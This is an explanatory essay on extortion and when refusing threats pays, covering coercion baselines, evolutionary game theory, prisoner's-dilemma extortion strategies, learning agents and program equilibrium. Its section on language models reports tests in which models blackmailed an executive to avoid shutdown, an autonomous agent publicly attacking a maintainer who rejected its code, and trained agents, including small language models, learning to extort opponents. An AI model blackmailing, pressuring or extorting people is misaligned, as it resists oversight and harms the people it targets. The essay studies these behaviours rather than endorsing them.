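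Armstrong asks of each version of the case whether it is blackmail. It is hard to say at which version the blackmail stops, and if the last one counts, a man who merely kept his own property is a blackmailer. Real disputes can be just as hard to classify. Armstrong points out that people can extort fair treatment, and that on some views of the default, many boycotts during the civil rights movement were extortion. A reader of Nesov's post gave the example of a firefighters' strike, in which the union and the city each accuse the other of endangering the public.

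Philosophers who study coercion have proposed several baselines. Nozick used the normal or expected course of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the problem with this baseline using his example of a slave owner who regularly beats a slave, and one day offers to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick would use whichever baseline the slave preferred. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote the standard book on coercion, asks whether the target would end up worse off than it ought to be, which often means whether someone would violate its rights. By that standard the bank isn't making a threat, because a borrower who doesn't pay has no right to keep the house.

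The philosopher Harry Frankfurt compares the target's position with what would have happened if the other party had never intervened. *Coercion* (2026), a companion handout on his work, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. David Zimmerman's baseline is similar. In an example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, an employer offers a pittance to someone destitute on an island while stopping the building of boats. The offer is better than starvation but no better than what the islander could have found on the mainland without the employer's interference. This baseline fits the sandal case quite well, because without the Baron the Countess could have bought the sandal from the shop. But it would also make anyone who gets to a shop first and resells what he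 finds there look suspect.

These baselines may help decide whether someone acted freely or is to blame for giving in, but they are less useful for deciding whether to refuse. The supplier loses the same contract whether or not the manufacturer has found a cheaper seller, so comparing that loss with a default can't show whether a reputation for refusing would have prevented it.

### What happens to a target known to refuse?

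The dependence test compares how someone treats a target he expects to pay with how he would treat one he knew would refuse. A commenter on one of Armstrong's posts described the test in terms of reputation, arguing that targets of extortion are better off if others know they won't respond to it, while people offered a trade are better off if others know they are willing to trade. When someone objected that this was only a new name for the default, the commenter replied that the comparison doesn't require any view about what is normal, because it varies what others believe about the target.

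A reader of Nesov's post had earlier suggested a similar test, which asks what the other party would do if it didn't think the target responded to incentives. Suppose a man demands $1,000 to rescue a drowning child. He is extorting the money if he would have rescued the child for free had he thought he couldn't get paid, but he is selling a service if he doesn't care whether the child drowns. The reader noticed that people could gain under this test by making themselves more callous, so that their threats looked like offers. Another objection was that the test doesn't specify what a target who doesn't respond to incentives would do. Asking about a target known to refuse avoids this problem.

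A demand is extortion if it wouldn't have been made to a target known to refuse, and if such a target is better off without it. The first condition, dependence, also holds for trade, since a salesman avoids people who never buy anything. The second separates the two, because the people the salesman avoids miss a purchase they might have wanted, whereas the target in the worked example keeps its 4 units. Another of Nesov's readers said "I want the trader to pick me," but said he would like a threatener to choose someone else.

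The bank would repossess the house of a borrower known to ignore its letters, because it wants its money back. It would also never have lent to him, which he should count as a loss. The bandits would kill farmers known to refuse, so the farmers should pay, although this gives bandits a reason to seem more willing to kill than they are. If the supplier couldn't receive messages, a manufacturer that had found a cheaper seller would still leave, and the supplier would wish it had been told. The manufacturer would have no reason to leave if it had no other seller.

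| Demand | Does punishing cost the threatener? | Is the target worse off than by default? | Would a target known to refuse avoid the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank will repossess the house | No | Not if the default is what the borrower is owed | No |
| Manufacturer with a cheaper seller | No | Only if the default is the existing contract | No |
| Manufacturer without one | Yes | Only if the default is the existing contract | Yes |
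| Bandits who gain by killing | No | Yes | No |
| "I will reject any offer below half" | Yes | Not if the default is no deal | Yes |

The last row is awkward for the dependence test. If proposers were known never to raise their offers, the second player would do better to take whatever she could get. Her announcement makes sense only because proposers respond to it, and a proposer gains by being known not to respond. "I will ignore all threats" has the same structure, since it leaves the speaker worse off whenever a threatener doesn't respond to it. The test therefore can't distinguish someone who insists on an even split from someone who demands nearly everything.

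Yudkowsky has written fiction about a civilization whose government makes no threats, in a technical sense of the word, but whose citizens reject unfair offers. One suggestion from readers about what that sense could be is that a threatener is trying to get more than well-coordinated rational players could get on average, at the others' expense. By that definition, someone who insists on half isn't making a threat. This seems sensible, but it requires a standard of fairness, so people who disagree about what is fair will disagree about who is making threats.

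A different problem arises when someone makes an example of one target to influence others. Suppose it costs a retailer $1 to investigate a supplier, and no supplier will sell for less than $10. One supplier quotes $10.50 and won't go lower. Investigating and buying from another would cost the retailer at least $11, but it walks away and publicizes the refusal so that other suppliers will quote less. A blackmailer with compromising photographs of several people could publish one person's to frighten the others. Someone known to refuse doesn't escape these threats, and might even be chosen as the example. The threats depend on whether targets in general give in, so a single target can do little to prevent them.

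### Boulders and charging animals

Frankfurt describes a man at a fork in the road. In one version, someone on the hillside will start an avalanche if he goes left. In the other, natural conditions will start it. The man goes right in both cases because he wants to live, and Frankfurt sees no basis for saying that he acts more freely in one than in the other. But the difference could matter to the man's policy. A reputation for going left regardless might make the road safe if the person on the hillside would leave such travelers alone, but it wouldn't prevent a natural avalanche.

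Wei Dai used boulders to object to Mikhail Samin's advice, given on LessWrong in 2024, about stones with "Threat" written on them. Samin had also recommended that a target who knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs should not give in. Wei Dai pointed out that a driver presumably knows nothing about a boulder's payoffs, so this seems to mean that the driver shouldn't swerve. The same goes for a charging animal too stupid to predict how people will react.

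Samin replied that by a stone he had meant a player with fixed behavior in a game with known payoffs. He expected FDT and UDT agents to swerve for a boulder if swerving didn't affect how many boulders came their way, and not to swerve to the extent that it brought more. He wasn't sure that swerving for an ordinary boulder counts as giving in at all. By the same reasoning, he thought a tenant should pay rent because the landlord would otherwise evict them and let the home to someone else, provided that the landlord hasn't changed his own preferences to make this true.

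Samin adds that a boulder made to influence others is still a threat, even if the person who became the boulder never tried to predict FDT and UDT agents in particular. This doesn't quite follow from his original answer, which depended on what swerving brings about rather than why the boulder exists. Suppose someone turns himself into a boulder because most drivers swerve, and then rolls at everyone. If a driver's refusal to swerve wouldn't have stopped him, the driver should get out of the way under the original answer, but not under the addition.

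Another participant suggested looking for an agent that benefits when the target gives in. If a company sends a boulder to collect money, the company is the threatener and the boulder is only its tool. This test works well against agents that act through representatives with no power to negotiate. But it doesn't show that refusing would work, because a company can benefit from the targets that pay without knowing or caring which ones will refuse.

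### Origin as evidence

The best policy for a target therefore depends on how responsive the threat is. Whether the threat's origin is strategic or accidental is only evidence of its responsiveness, and that evidence can be misleading in either case.

In the worked example, suppose the threat reaches every target known to pay and one in ten of those known to refuse, perhaps because the threatener sometimes misjudges them. A policy of refusing then loses 1 unit on average, and a policy of paying loses 4. If the threat reached four in ten refusers, the two policies would lose the same amount, and if it reached more, paying would lose less.

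When a designer can't tell targets apart, his threat is deliberate but doesn't depend on how any one of them would respond. Suppose he threatens 1,000 targets and 300 of them pay. He gains 1,200 units from the payers and spends 700 punishing the rest, for a net gain of 500. If one payer had been a refuser instead, he would have made 495 and still sent the threat, and she would have lost 10 units instead of 4. The threat is strategic in origin, but for her it is like a falling boulder because refusing would not have prevented it.

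This changes if other targets decide the way she does. If 150 of the payers share her decision procedure and it recommends refusing, only 150 targets will pay and the designer will lose 250. If he foresees this, he won't send the threat. Fiona would take the other 149 into account, while Carl would treat their choices as fixed and pay. So even a target that accepts FDT needs to know how many others reason the same way, and whether the threatener would notice if they all refused.

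Some threats also arise without anyone planning them, but persist only because targets pay. One example, from the discussion of Armstrong's work, is a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back at a high price. Suppose photographers don't look for such couples, but those who happen to work where there are none can't make a living and change jobs. The photographers who remain never decided to live off adulterers, but they would have to leave the trade too if couples stopped paying.

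The warehouse guard could become responsive in a similar way. Suppose its owner notices that the garbled habit brings in money and decides not to correct it. The habit began by accident, but it now survives because targets pay. If they all refused, each punishment would cost the owner 1 unit and bring in nothing, so he would have a reason to retrain the system. Targets who refused before the retraining would each lose 10, and most of the benefit would go to targets the system had not yet met.

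## How can a threat-making policy arise without anyone choosing it?

The warehouse guard's habit survives because someone notices that it brings in money. Natural selection can preserve a threat without anyone noticing its benefits. Animals that bully their neighbors leave more offspring if the neighbors usually give way, and fewer if the neighbors usually fight back. The bullying arises by accident, but it lasts only as long as it helps the animals reproduce.

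### Threats that spread because targets pay

Suppose some animals in a large population threaten everyone they meet, while the rest never threaten. The threat-makers can't tell who will refuse. If a share *r* of targets refuse, a threat-maker with the payoffs of the worked example earns an average of

4(1 − *r*) − *r* = 4 − 5*r*

per encounter, and an animal that never threatens earns 0. If animals that earn more leave more offspring, threat-making spreads while *r* is below 0.8 and dies out when *r* is above it. A designer would do the same sum before installing a threat, but here nobody does it. The threat-makers simply become more or less common.

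A single refusal changes very little. If 6,000 of 10,000 targets refuse, threat-makers earn 1 unit per encounter, and one more refuser lowers their earnings by 0.0005 units. More than 2,000 payers would have to start refusing before threat-making became unprofitable, and each would lose 6 more units whenever it was threatened. Refusing also can't prevent the threat the target faces now, because the threatener inherited its policy from ancestors that met other targets.

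Selection also acts on the targets, and it works against refusal. If a share *x* of the animals a target meets are threat-makers, a payer loses 4*x* per encounter and a refuser loses 10*x*. Payers therefore leave more offspring, so *r* falls and threat-making becomes more profitable still. A population with no threat-makers and 90% refusers is safe for a while, because a new threat-maker would lose half a unit per encounter. But refusing brings no advantage when nobody makes threats, and any threat-maker that does appear hurts refusers more than payers, so the share of refusers can fall below 80%.

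If threat-makers can recognize refusers, individual refusers do better, but threat-making also survives more easily. Suppose threat-makers threaten every payer but only one refuser in ten. Refusers then lose less than payers, so refusal spreads. Because threat-makers waste little effort on refusers, though, threatening stays profitable until almost 98% of targets refuse.

### Anger as a commitment

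This calculation assumes that threat-makers really punish, but some might only bluff. A bluffer earns 4(1 − *r*), which is *r* more than a punisher earns, because it avoids the loss from punishing. Bluffers therefore replace punishers wherever anyone refuses, unless targets can tell the two apart. Once fewer than four threats in ten are real, a target loses less on average by refusing than by paying, and the practice may collapse.

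In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank suggested that anger makes people willing to retaliate even when they lose money by it. In his example, a thief wants a man's $200 briefcase, and taking the thief to court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings. If the thief knows that the owner cares only about money, he can steal the briefcase safely. If he can see that the owner would be outraged and would go to court anyway, he leaves it alone. Frank thought that emotions are useful in this way because they show in people's faces and voices and are hard to fake. The owner is defending himself, but the same temper would also help a bully, or a target who wanted to be known for refusing threats.

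Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to model this in 1992, now called the indirect evolutionary approach. An animal chooses whatever best satisfies its preferences, but its number of offspring depends on its material payoffs, which may differ from its satisfaction. Suppose an angry animal gets satisfaction worth 3 units from punishing a target that refuses its demand. It loses 1 material unit by punishing, so punishing feels like a gain of 2. A calm animal would feel only the loss, so it doesn't punish. If targets can tell the two apart, they give the angry animal 4 units and the calm one nothing. Anger then spreads, even though the angry animals never have to punish anyone.

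Like the sadists in Schelling's example, an angry animal enjoys punishing, so it has no reason to avoid targets that are known to refuse. Refusal won't stop it from making threats during its lifetime, but if enough targets refuse, its descendants will become rarer.

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied a population whose members meet in random pairs to play a game. They showed that which outcomes can be stable depends on whether players can observe each other's preferences. If they can, a stable outcome must be efficient, which here means that no other way of playing would give everyone more on average. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that nobody could earn more by acting differently.

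Selection can get rid of destructive fights and leave extortion in place. In the worked example, efficiency rules out a population in which punishment is common, since each punishment destroys 11 units. It doesn't rule out threats that targets always give in to, because giving in only moves 4 units from one animal to another. Even when preferences are hidden, a population in which every target gives in meets the equilibrium condition, since punishers who never meet a refuser do exactly as well as bluffers.

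Whether a threat-making policy evolves depends largely on whom the threat-makers meet. An agent may threaten everyone if its ancestors lived among others who gave in to threats, or never threaten at all if those others refused. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay on conflict between advanced AIs, argues more generally that one can't call a way of bargaining "more effective" without specifying the opponents, so capable agents with different histories may bargain differently. The essay accepts that evolution tends to produce a taste for fair, symmetric splits, but questions whether AIs will necessarily share it.

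### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other through their choices, so they can make threats without speaking.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a simple strategy can force an opponent to accept an unfair share in this game. Researchers had assumed for decades that this was impossible. The paper describes a family of "zero-determinant" strategies, named after a step in the proof. The extortionate ones guarantee that the player's surplus over the mutual defection payoff of 1 is a fixed multiple of the opponent's surplus.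 The table gives the paper's example with a multiple of 3.

| Last round | Extortioner got | Opponent got | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner then averages 3.73 per round and the opponent 1.91. If the opponent always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating too, and both get 1. The opponent does best by cooperating every time, although the extortioner's surplus over 1 is then three times as large as the opponent's (2.73 compared with 0.91).

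*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that this works whatever the opponent does. Count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In each row of the table, the extortioner's next chance of cooperating equals her last move plus an adjustment, which is her surplus minus three times the opponent's, divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for example, the adjustment is (2 − 6)/26, or −2/13, so her chance of cooperating is 11/13. Over a long game, the average of her next moves must be almost the same as the average of her last moves, because both come from the same sequence, shifted by one round. The adjustments therefore average out to zero, which requires her average surplus to be three times the opponent's.

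Whether this is extortion in the ordinary sense depends on the baseline, because the opponent gets more than he would from mutual defection but less than the 3 he would get from a fair partner. Press and Dyson compare the game to the ultimatum game when the opponent understands what is going on. He might reject the unfair split in the hope that the extortioner will lower her share. But they write that "his resistance is futile" if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch".

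An opponent who doesn't think about the extortioner at all is expected to give in. In one simulation, the extortioner demanded five times the opponent's surplus, and the opponent kept making small changes to his strategy that raised his score. In every run, he ended up cooperating fully and earned 1.59 per round, while the extortioner earned 3.94.

### Extortion in evolving populations

An extortioner who beats every opponent may still do badly in a population, because her success produces more extortioners, and when two of them meet, both get only the mutual defection payoff. Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which individuals tended to copy high-scoring strategies and occasionally switched at random. Extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped populations escape from constant defection. They could spread among defectors because they do no worse against defectors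 than defectors themselves do, and more cooperative strategies could then take over.

In large populations, the main winner was "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. Head to head, it beats an extortioner with an extortion factor of 3 in any population of more than four individuals. The researchers then allowed every strategy that depends only on the previous round. Selection favored extortion only in very small populations (up to about 10 individuals with the payoffs they used), where relative payoff matters more than absolute payoff. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* also found that extortioners play only a temporary role in large populations.

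The results changed when the two players came from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, so that extortioners never met their own kind. Neither population could extort the other if both evolved at the same speed. But when the microbes evolved faster, they quickly adapted to whatever their hosts did, and the hosts gradually came to extort them. In one simulation, the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. Biologists call this the Red King effect, since the slower side wins. The slow hosts do well because refusal takes so long to affect them. A host that adapted quickly would soon be tempted to defect against its now cooperative microbes, and would lose the arrangement that made them cooperate.

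### How people respond to extortion

People don't always give in as the theory predicts. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 German students each played 60 rounds for money against one of four computer programs, without being told that their opponent was a program. Two programs were extortionate, and the stronger one demanded three times the student's surplus. The other two were generous and let the student come out ahead. Students could expect to earn most by always cooperating, whichever program they faced.

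Both extortionate programs earned more than the students who played them, but less than the generous programs. The extortionate programs averaged 19.2 and 20.8 cents per round, compared with 23.5 and 23.7 cents for the generous ones. Students cooperated 34.2% of the time against extortion and 67.7% of the time against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, while only one of the 30 facing a generous program did the same. For each 10% that students reduced their cooperation with the strong extortionate program, they lost 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9 cents.

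The programs couldn't change, so this resistance could not have improved the students' terms, though it would have made more sense against a human extortioner who might give up. Two years later, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* described an experiment with longer games in which people knew they were playing a computer. After some learning, they cooperated about as much with extortioners as with generous programs, and more than half of the extortioners averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. People may resist less when they know there is no person to influence. But the longer games also gave them more time to learn that cooperating earned them more, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from knowing they were playing a computer.

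Resistance can succeed against an extortioner who learns. *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner who wants to maximize her own payoff eventually does best by offering a fair split. But according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortioners are harder to discipline if they gain something extra from outscoring their opponents. In the worked example, punishing costs the threatener 1 and the target 10. A threatener rewarded for the difference between their payoffs would therefore prefer a refusal, since it would come out 9 ahead by punishing, compared with 8 if the target paid.

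### Learning agents that come to extort each other

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat behavior that earned high rewards. When two agents train together, each is part of the other's environment, so an agent may learn to influence what the other learns if doing so earns it more reward. Researchers call this opponent shaping. It can produce a policy of making threats even if the developers wrote nothing about threats into either agent.

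In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested opponent shaping with two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The naive learner updated itself after every 20-round game to earn more in the next. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated itself only after five such games, so its training rewarded it for changing what its opponent learned. When two naive learners played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting and earned 1.00 per round. When the shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and the naive learner 0.10.

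This is more than any of Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies could get. The victim also does worse than it would by refusing, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round. The shaper cooperated just enough early in training to teach its opponent to cooperate, then slowly stopped. Opponents that started out less cooperative needed longer encouragement before the shaper could exploit them.

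The chicken game is closer to an ordinary threat. Each player can swerve or go straight, and both do very badly if neither swerves. The shaper quickly stopped swerving and its opponent learned to give way, so the shaper scored 2.98 per round and its opponent 1.01. Two naive learners averaged 2.00 each because the one that gave way varied from run to run. These experiments used a tiny model choosing between one-word moves, so they show that training can produce this behavior but not how often it happens in larger systems.

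The shaper's training was arranged to let it influence another learner. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that extortion can emerge with less deliberate setup. They used small neural networks that played 100-round games. They first trained an agent against many randomly generated fixed strategies, and it learned to identify what kind of opponent it faced during each game and adapt. Adapting this way, without any change to the agent's weights, is called in-context learning. The researchers then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to push the adaptable one into cooperating on unfair terms.

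When two such extortioners met, each pushed the other toward cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect until both cooperated. The researchers got the same result in a single training run in which agents played half their games against other learners and half against random fixed strategies. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents defected against each other. These agents didn't need to adapt during the game, so others had nothing to exploit and the pressure to cooperate never developed. The results were less reliable with a second, standard training method, under which some pairs of extortioners cooperated at first and later went back to defecting.

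In both studies, the agents learned to extort because their opponents adapted. An opponent that always defected would have given them no reward for extorting. During training, the policy depends on how targets respond, much as it does under natural selection, but over thousands of games rather than generations.

### Language models that blackmailed in tests

The best-known machine threats arose differently, in tests that the AI company Anthropic ran in 2025. It gave language models control of a fictional company's email, where a model would learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), it tested 16 models from several developers in this and other scenarios. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted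 to blackmail or corporate espionage when this was necessary to pursue their goals. Anthropic knew of no such cases outside tests at the time.

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail in *Teaching Claude Why*. They focused on Claude 4, the company's model family at the time of the tests. The training meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, or the training meant to make it more capable might have taught it bad habits. The third possibility was that the safety training had a gap. It consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it taught the model little about how to behave when using software tools to act on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model would then fall back on what it had learned from its original training text.

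They think the third explanation is largely right, which is that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and does what an AI in such a story would do, most likely because its training data included a lot of science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In their experiments, further reinforcement learning made the models better behaved, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning had caused the problem.

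The last of these findings is fairly strong evidence that rewards in training didn't teach the model to blackmail. The evidence for the science-fiction explanation is less direct, because good stories could improve a model's behavior even if bad stories hadn't caused the problem. The explanation does fit the fact that models from many companies, all trained on much the same text, behaved similarly. If it is right, nobody chose the policy, and no executive ever reinforced it by giving in. But the humans and fictional characters the model imitates usually blackmail people because they expect their victims to give in, so the model may have copied strategic behavior without the experience that normally sustains it.

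The tests provide little evidence about whether refusal would make a difference. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehavior, had a language model count a response as blackmail only if it contacted the person and implied that private information would come out unless he complied. Reporting him to others didn't count. A score like this measures how often a model makes threats, but not whether it would carry them out or would have threatened an executive known to ignore blackmail. A model pursuing a goal might have tried something else with such an executive, while one continuing a familiar plot might have threatened him anyway.

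*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a later case outside the laboratory. An autonomous agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. After a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision. The attack came after his refusal and took the agent almost no effort, so a reputation for refusing might not have protected him.

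Anthropic's own models now blackmail much less in the original tests because the company measured the behavior and trained against it, not because executives stood firm. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios only reduced the average misbehavior rate across three tests, including blackmail, from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed but still misbehaved in very different situations more often than later models did.

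### How soon refusal makes a difference

In the worked example, a target loses 6 units more by refusing than by paying, and saves 4 units each time its refusal prevents a later demand that it would have paid. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more than 1.5 such demands on average, counting demands on others the target cares about. How likely this is depends on what can still change in the threatener and how quickly.

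| Source of the policy | What refusal could change | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How common threat-makers are | Over generations, if enough targets refuse |
| A fixed extortion strategy | Nothing, unless its owner revises it | When the owner next looks at the results |
| An agent still in training | What the agent learns | At its next update |
| A trained agent that adapts in context | How it plays the current game | Within the game |
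| A language model imitating its training text | Perhaps its next message, but this is largely untested | Within the conversation, if at all |

A threatener can move from one row to another. An agent stops learning from refusals when its developer freezes its weights, and becomes responsive again if the developer starts retraining it on records of its past encounters. Even a target that knew how the threatener's policy first arose would therefore still need to find out whether the threatener or anyone in charge of it was still learning from the results.

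## What does reading the counterparty's decision procedure reveal?

A target that can read the threatener's code can find out some of this. For example, if the code has no step that changes the system after an encounter, refusing won't teach the threatener anything. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied agents that can read each other's code. Most of their work is about cooperation, but the methods that let two programs cooperate also let one extort the other.

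### Programs that recognize their copies

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then acts for its player. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching to a different program while the other's stays the same.

The usual illustration is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player can either cooperate, which gives the other player $3, or defect, which gives the defector $1. Two cooperators get $3 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a lone defector gets $4 while the other player gets nothing. Each player earns $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect.

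Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that gets around this. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it and introduced the term "program equilibrium" in *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). The program compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $3. A player who switches to anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most $1.

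But the texts must match exactly. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Oesterheld points out that one extra space makes the programs defect, and so does writing the same rule in a different order, as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". He also recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

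### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms can also describe programs, because any program can be written as a number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

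What FairBot does against its own copy is harder to work out. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb settles which one happens. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself.

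If the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The axioms can prove this implication from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, they therefore also prove the statement itself, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programs aren't identical, for example if they are written in different programming languages. A proof that the first cooperates makes the second cooperate, and vice versa. A proof that both cooperate would therefore make both cooperate, and Löb's theorem again shows that such a proof exists.

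FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could gain an extra dollar by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in this case. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and will defect against a program that always defects. A target would want to run a similar check on a threatener, because it uses the other program's code to find out how that program would treat an opponent it isn't currently facing.

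Real programs have to stop searching for proofs at some point. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that only look for proofs up to a certain length. One of them, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its counterparty will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof is too long to fit. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Another program, DUPOC, defects unless it finds a proof that its counterparty will cooperate.

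DUPOC cooperates with its copy for the same reason as FairBot, given a long enough limit. CUPOD looks more trusting but defects against its copy. A proof that CUPOD defects would cause it to defect, so Löb's theorem supplies a proof of defection. Someone who can read every line of a short program may therefore still be wrong about what it will do.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, DUPOC must be the one that defects.

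### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run the other program and copy what it does. But if both do this, each keeps running the other and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that ends this loop at random. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does.

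When two such programs meet and ε is 5%, each runs a chain of 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation, and each program before it copies that move, so both players always get $3.

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose one player submits a program that cooperates with probability *q*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and the player earns an average of

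(1 − *q*) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*

dollars. As long as ε is below two thirds, this increases with *q* and reaches $3 when the player always cooperates. A player who always defects earns only $1.15 when ε is 5%. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that simulation has a practical advantage: one can run a large neural network even though it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. But the method fails with three players. Each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts nearly two more on average, and they multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which lets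 them coordinate how deep the simulations go.

### Extortion as a program equilibrium

Programs can sustain outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz defined a player's threat point as the most it can get when the others act to minimize its payoff. He proved that a program equilibrium exists for every outcome that the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem. In Tennenholtz's construction, all players submit the same program, which carries out the agreed actions if all the programs match. If one player's program is different, the others minimize that player's payoff.

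The theorem does not require the outcome to be fair. The worked example becomes a program game if both parties act at the same time. The target pays or refuses, and the threatener punishes the target or leaves it alone. The table gives the target's payoff first.

| | Threatener leaves target alone | Threatener punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays | −4, +4 | −14, +3 |
| Target refuses | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |

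Without programs, the target is always 4 units better off refusing, and the threatener is always 1 unit better off not punishing. The only equilibrium is that nobody pays and nobody punishes. Now let both parties submit the following program:

- If the other program is identical to this one, the target pays and the threatener leaves it alone.
- If the other program is different, the target refuses and the threatener punishes.

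The target pays and ends up with −4. If it submitted any other program, the threatener would punish it, leaving it with at most −10. The threatener ends up with 4, but would get at most 0 if it submitted any other program, because the target would refuse to pay. Neither gains by switching, so extortion is a program equilibrium. The same construction works for any demand up to 10, the full amount of the harm.

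Extortion can also work without matching texts. Suppose the threatener's program leaves the target alone with 5% probability, and otherwise runs the target's program and punishes if it refuses. The target's program pays with 5% probability, and otherwise runs the threatener's program and pays if it won't punish. When the two meet, the target always pays and the threatener never punishes. A target that switched to always refusing would suffer punishment 95% of the time and average −9.5. A threatener that switched to always punishing would average −0.8. These are Oesterheld's cooperative programs with the actions renamed. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) proves a similar folk theorem for two players whose strategies respond directly to each other's actions, so extortion doesn't need source code if each side can condition its choice on the other's.

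Refusal is also an equilibrium. If the target's program refuses no matter what the threatener's program is, and the threatener's program never punishes, neither player can gain by changing programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every pure equilibrium of the original game (one in which nobody randomizes) remains an equilibrium when players submit programs. The theory therefore shows that mutual transparency makes extortion possible, but not that it makes it likely.

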